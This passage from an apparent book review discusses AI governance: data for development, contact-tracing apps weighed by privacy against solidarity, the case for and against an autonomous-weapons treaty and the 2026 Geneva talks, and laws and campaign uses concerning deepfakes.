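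Letouzé, Oliver, Lepri and Vinck doubt that missing data is the main problem. They argue that many leaders already know enough but have little incentive to act, and that better data can help them watch their citizens. Talk of a data shortage may even give an incompetent government an excuse. The closure of USAID in 2025 supports their view, since it was not caused by a lack of sanitation statistics.

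One proposal is a "human AI culture", in which societies would use AI as a tool and also imitate the way it learns, by trying policies, measuring the effects and making corrections. People would have more control over data about themselves, perhaps through data cooperatives. The analogy is weak because engineers give an AI system its goal, while much of politics is disagreement about goals. The boldest and most concrete suggestion is to use AI to monitor indicators that governments would rather avoid, such as the number of journalists killed or kidnapped.

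The two chapters are more compatible than they look. Good measurement helps when someone with power has agreed to act on the result, as in Cambodia. Letouzé and his co-authors explain why such agreement is so often missing, but say much less about how to get it.

### When good purposes collide

Even when people agree on a purpose, it may conflict with another. Voarino and Régis use the principles of the Montreal Declaration to examine such conflicts in the COVID-19 pandemic. Contact-tracing apps, not all of which used AI, recorded whom people had met so that those contacts could learn of a possible infection. The principle of privacy counted against sharing this information, but solidarity counted in favour because sharing it could protect elderly people and essential workers and end lockdowns sooner.

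Voarino and Régis rank neither principle above the other. They use the capability approach of the economist Amartya Sen, who judges development by what people are actually able to do and be. They judge a technology by whether it gives people a real opportunity that they lacked, and whether people are free to use it or refuse it. They conclude that a loss of privacy is justified only if it brings a real gain in solidarity for everyone who bears the loss. The people affected should also help design the system.

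Many apps failed on the first question. According to estimates, 50% to 70% of the population had to use an app for it to work. Both people in an encounter must have the app, so if a share *p* of the population uses it and people mix at random, it can register only *p*² of encounters. That is 36% at 60% uptake, but 4% at 20%. In the summer of 2020, the French app had 1.9 million downloads but had sent only 14 notifications, so there was hardly any solidarity to weigh against the privacy its users gave up.

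The approach is good at exposing false dilemmas like this one. It is less useful when a system would work if enough people joined but many prefer not to, or when a government must decide before anyone knows whether the system works.

### Autonomous weapons and deepfakes

Marijan and Muñoz write about uses of AI that they think no benefit can justify. They define the weaponization of AI as both building it into weapons and using it with ill intent to cause harm internationally. Autonomous weapons fall under the first part of this definition and deepfakes mostly under the second. Marijan and Muñoz discuss them together because both could escalate conflicts, destabilise international relations and make it harder for victims to get justice. Discussions of ethical AI had also neglected both. The UNESCO Recommendation says that people should not cede life-and-death decisions to AI systems, but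 Marijan and Muñoz note that UNESCO's work on AI excludes military applications.

An autonomous weapon stores a profile of its targets and applies force when its sensors detect a match, so the user doesn't choose the specific target or the exact time and place of the attack. Marijan and Muñoz avoid the common phrase "lethal autonomous weapons" because using a weapon that only wounds can still break the laws of war.

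*Missing Links in AI Governance* says that no fully autonomous weapon exists yet. But it also describes the Israeli-made Harpy, which can circle for up to nine hours searching for enemy radar signals, then dive onto the source and explode. The Harpy seems to meet the book's definition of a fully autonomous weapon. This matters because some governments oppose a treaty, arguing that there is nothing to regulate yet.

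Their most basic objection is moral. A machine cannot understand what it means to take a life, so letting it decide to do so violates human dignity, even when the victim is a soldier. The laws of war also require an attacker to judge who is a civilian and who is a combatant, and to weigh likely civilian deaths against the military advantage. If a machine gets this wrong, the programmer, the commander and the user can each blame somebody else.

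Autonomous weapons might mistake a crutch for a gun, or misidentify darker-skinned women as targets if the image recognition works badly for them. Governments could use the weapons at home, through the police. Countries that risk fewer of their own soldiers might go to war more readily, and armed groups could capture or buy the technology. Since no operator has to guide each weapon, one person could launch thousands at once.

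As evidence, *Missing Links in AI Governance* cites an American drone strike in 2021 that killed an aid worker and nine other people, seven of them children, after analysts misread his movements as suspicious. The strike shows that remote warfare is less precise than its supporters claim. But people made that mistake, so it doesn't show that a machine would have done worse.

### The argument over a treaty

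Marijan and Muñoz want a treaty that bans autonomous weapons aimed at people and any that their users cannot meaningfully control, and sets binding rules for all others. They think codes of conduct would not be enough because no state would have to obey them.

Opponents reply that a treaty is premature, because there is no agreed definition and nobody knows how the technology will develop. They also say that autonomous weapons could be more precise than other weapons, and they fear falling behind rivals. The chapter barely discusses some stronger military arguments. Incoming missiles can leave too little time for a human decision, and jamming can cut the link between a drone and its operator. Inspectors would also struggle to verify a ban, since a software update may be enough to turn a permitted drone into a forbidden one.

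Marijan and Muñoz respond well to the objection that it is too early to ban autonomous weapons. States banned blinding laser weapons in 1995, before any army had used them, and began negotiating the ban on cluster munitions without an agreed definition. They also point out that some of the countries asking for more time, including Russia, Israel and the United States, were investing heavily in autonomous weapons. Their proposal would probably allow missile defences, which don't target people. They have no real answer on jamming or verification. They cite the treaty against anti-personnel mines as proof that bans work, but five countries that border Russia have since left it.

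The talks take place under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose members have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 and decide by consensus. Before the members' review conference in Geneva in November 2026, *Regulating ‘Killer Robots’* (Travers, 2026) described it as a chance to settle what could form the basis of a future agreement. At the halfway point, 98 countries wanted binding rules, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. But the convention's 128 parties could not agree on a mandate to negotiate them, as Ziegler (2026) reported in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*.

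Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reported that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report. States agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" whose legal status is undecided. The Japanese news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun (2026) reported that experts will continue drafting until 2028 and recommend whether the text should be binding. In 2021, Marijan and Muñoz counted 31 countries in favour of a ban. Support for binding rules now looks much broader, but a single objector can still block them. Marijan and Muñoz suggest taking the question to another forum, as supporters of the mine and cluster-munition treaties did. A treaty reached that way could set a standard, but the countries whose weapons matter most probably wouldn't join.

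### Deepfakes and the law

Marijan and Muñoz explain how people make deepfakes with two competing programs. One generates an image, video or recording, and the other tries to detect that it is fake. Whenever the detector succeeds, the generator adjusts, until its output is hard to tell from the real thing.

The deepfake harm the authors document best is sexual. About 90% of the deepfakes found at the time were pornographic, and most targeted women. Someone used a fake video to smear the Indian journalist Rana Ayyub after she called for justice in a rape case. The authors also fear forged statements by political leaders, especially in places already close to violence. Their main example is an attempted coup in Gabon in 2019, after the ailing president appeared in an odd-looking video. They say people thought the video was a deepfake, but later analysis found no proof of that. The case better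 supports another of their points, that people distrust real recordings because they might be deepfakes.

They would ban non-consensual pornography and any other deepfake made without the subject's consent. Permitted deepfakes would carry a conspicuous label within the image or video itself, and platforms would have to remove malicious material quickly. The consent rule goes too far because it would forbid much political satire, although the authors recognise that regulation has to leave room for free expression.

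Lawmakers have made the most progress on sexual images. The American Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images without consent, including fabricated ones, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. The EU's AI Act requires people who publish deepfakes to disclose that they are artificial, with lighter duties for art and satire. Political deepfakes are harder to restrict. In 2025 a federal judge struck down a California law against deceptive election deepfakes because it violated freedom of speech.

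American campaigns were already using the technology in 2023. In April the Republican National Committee released an advert of AI-generated scenes from an imagined second term for Joe Biden, with a small label saying so. In June Ron DeSantis's presidential campaign posted a video that mixed real photographs of Donald Trump with fabricated ones of him embracing Anthony Fauci, a leading government scientist during the pandemic, and did not label the fakes. By the midterm elections of November 2026, AI-made adverts had become a regular part of campaigning. The two early examples suggest that some campaigns will leave AI material unlabelled unless the law stops them, though they don't show whether such adverts deceive anyone or change votes. A useful law would have to treat a forged photograph of an opponent more strictly than an imagined street scene.
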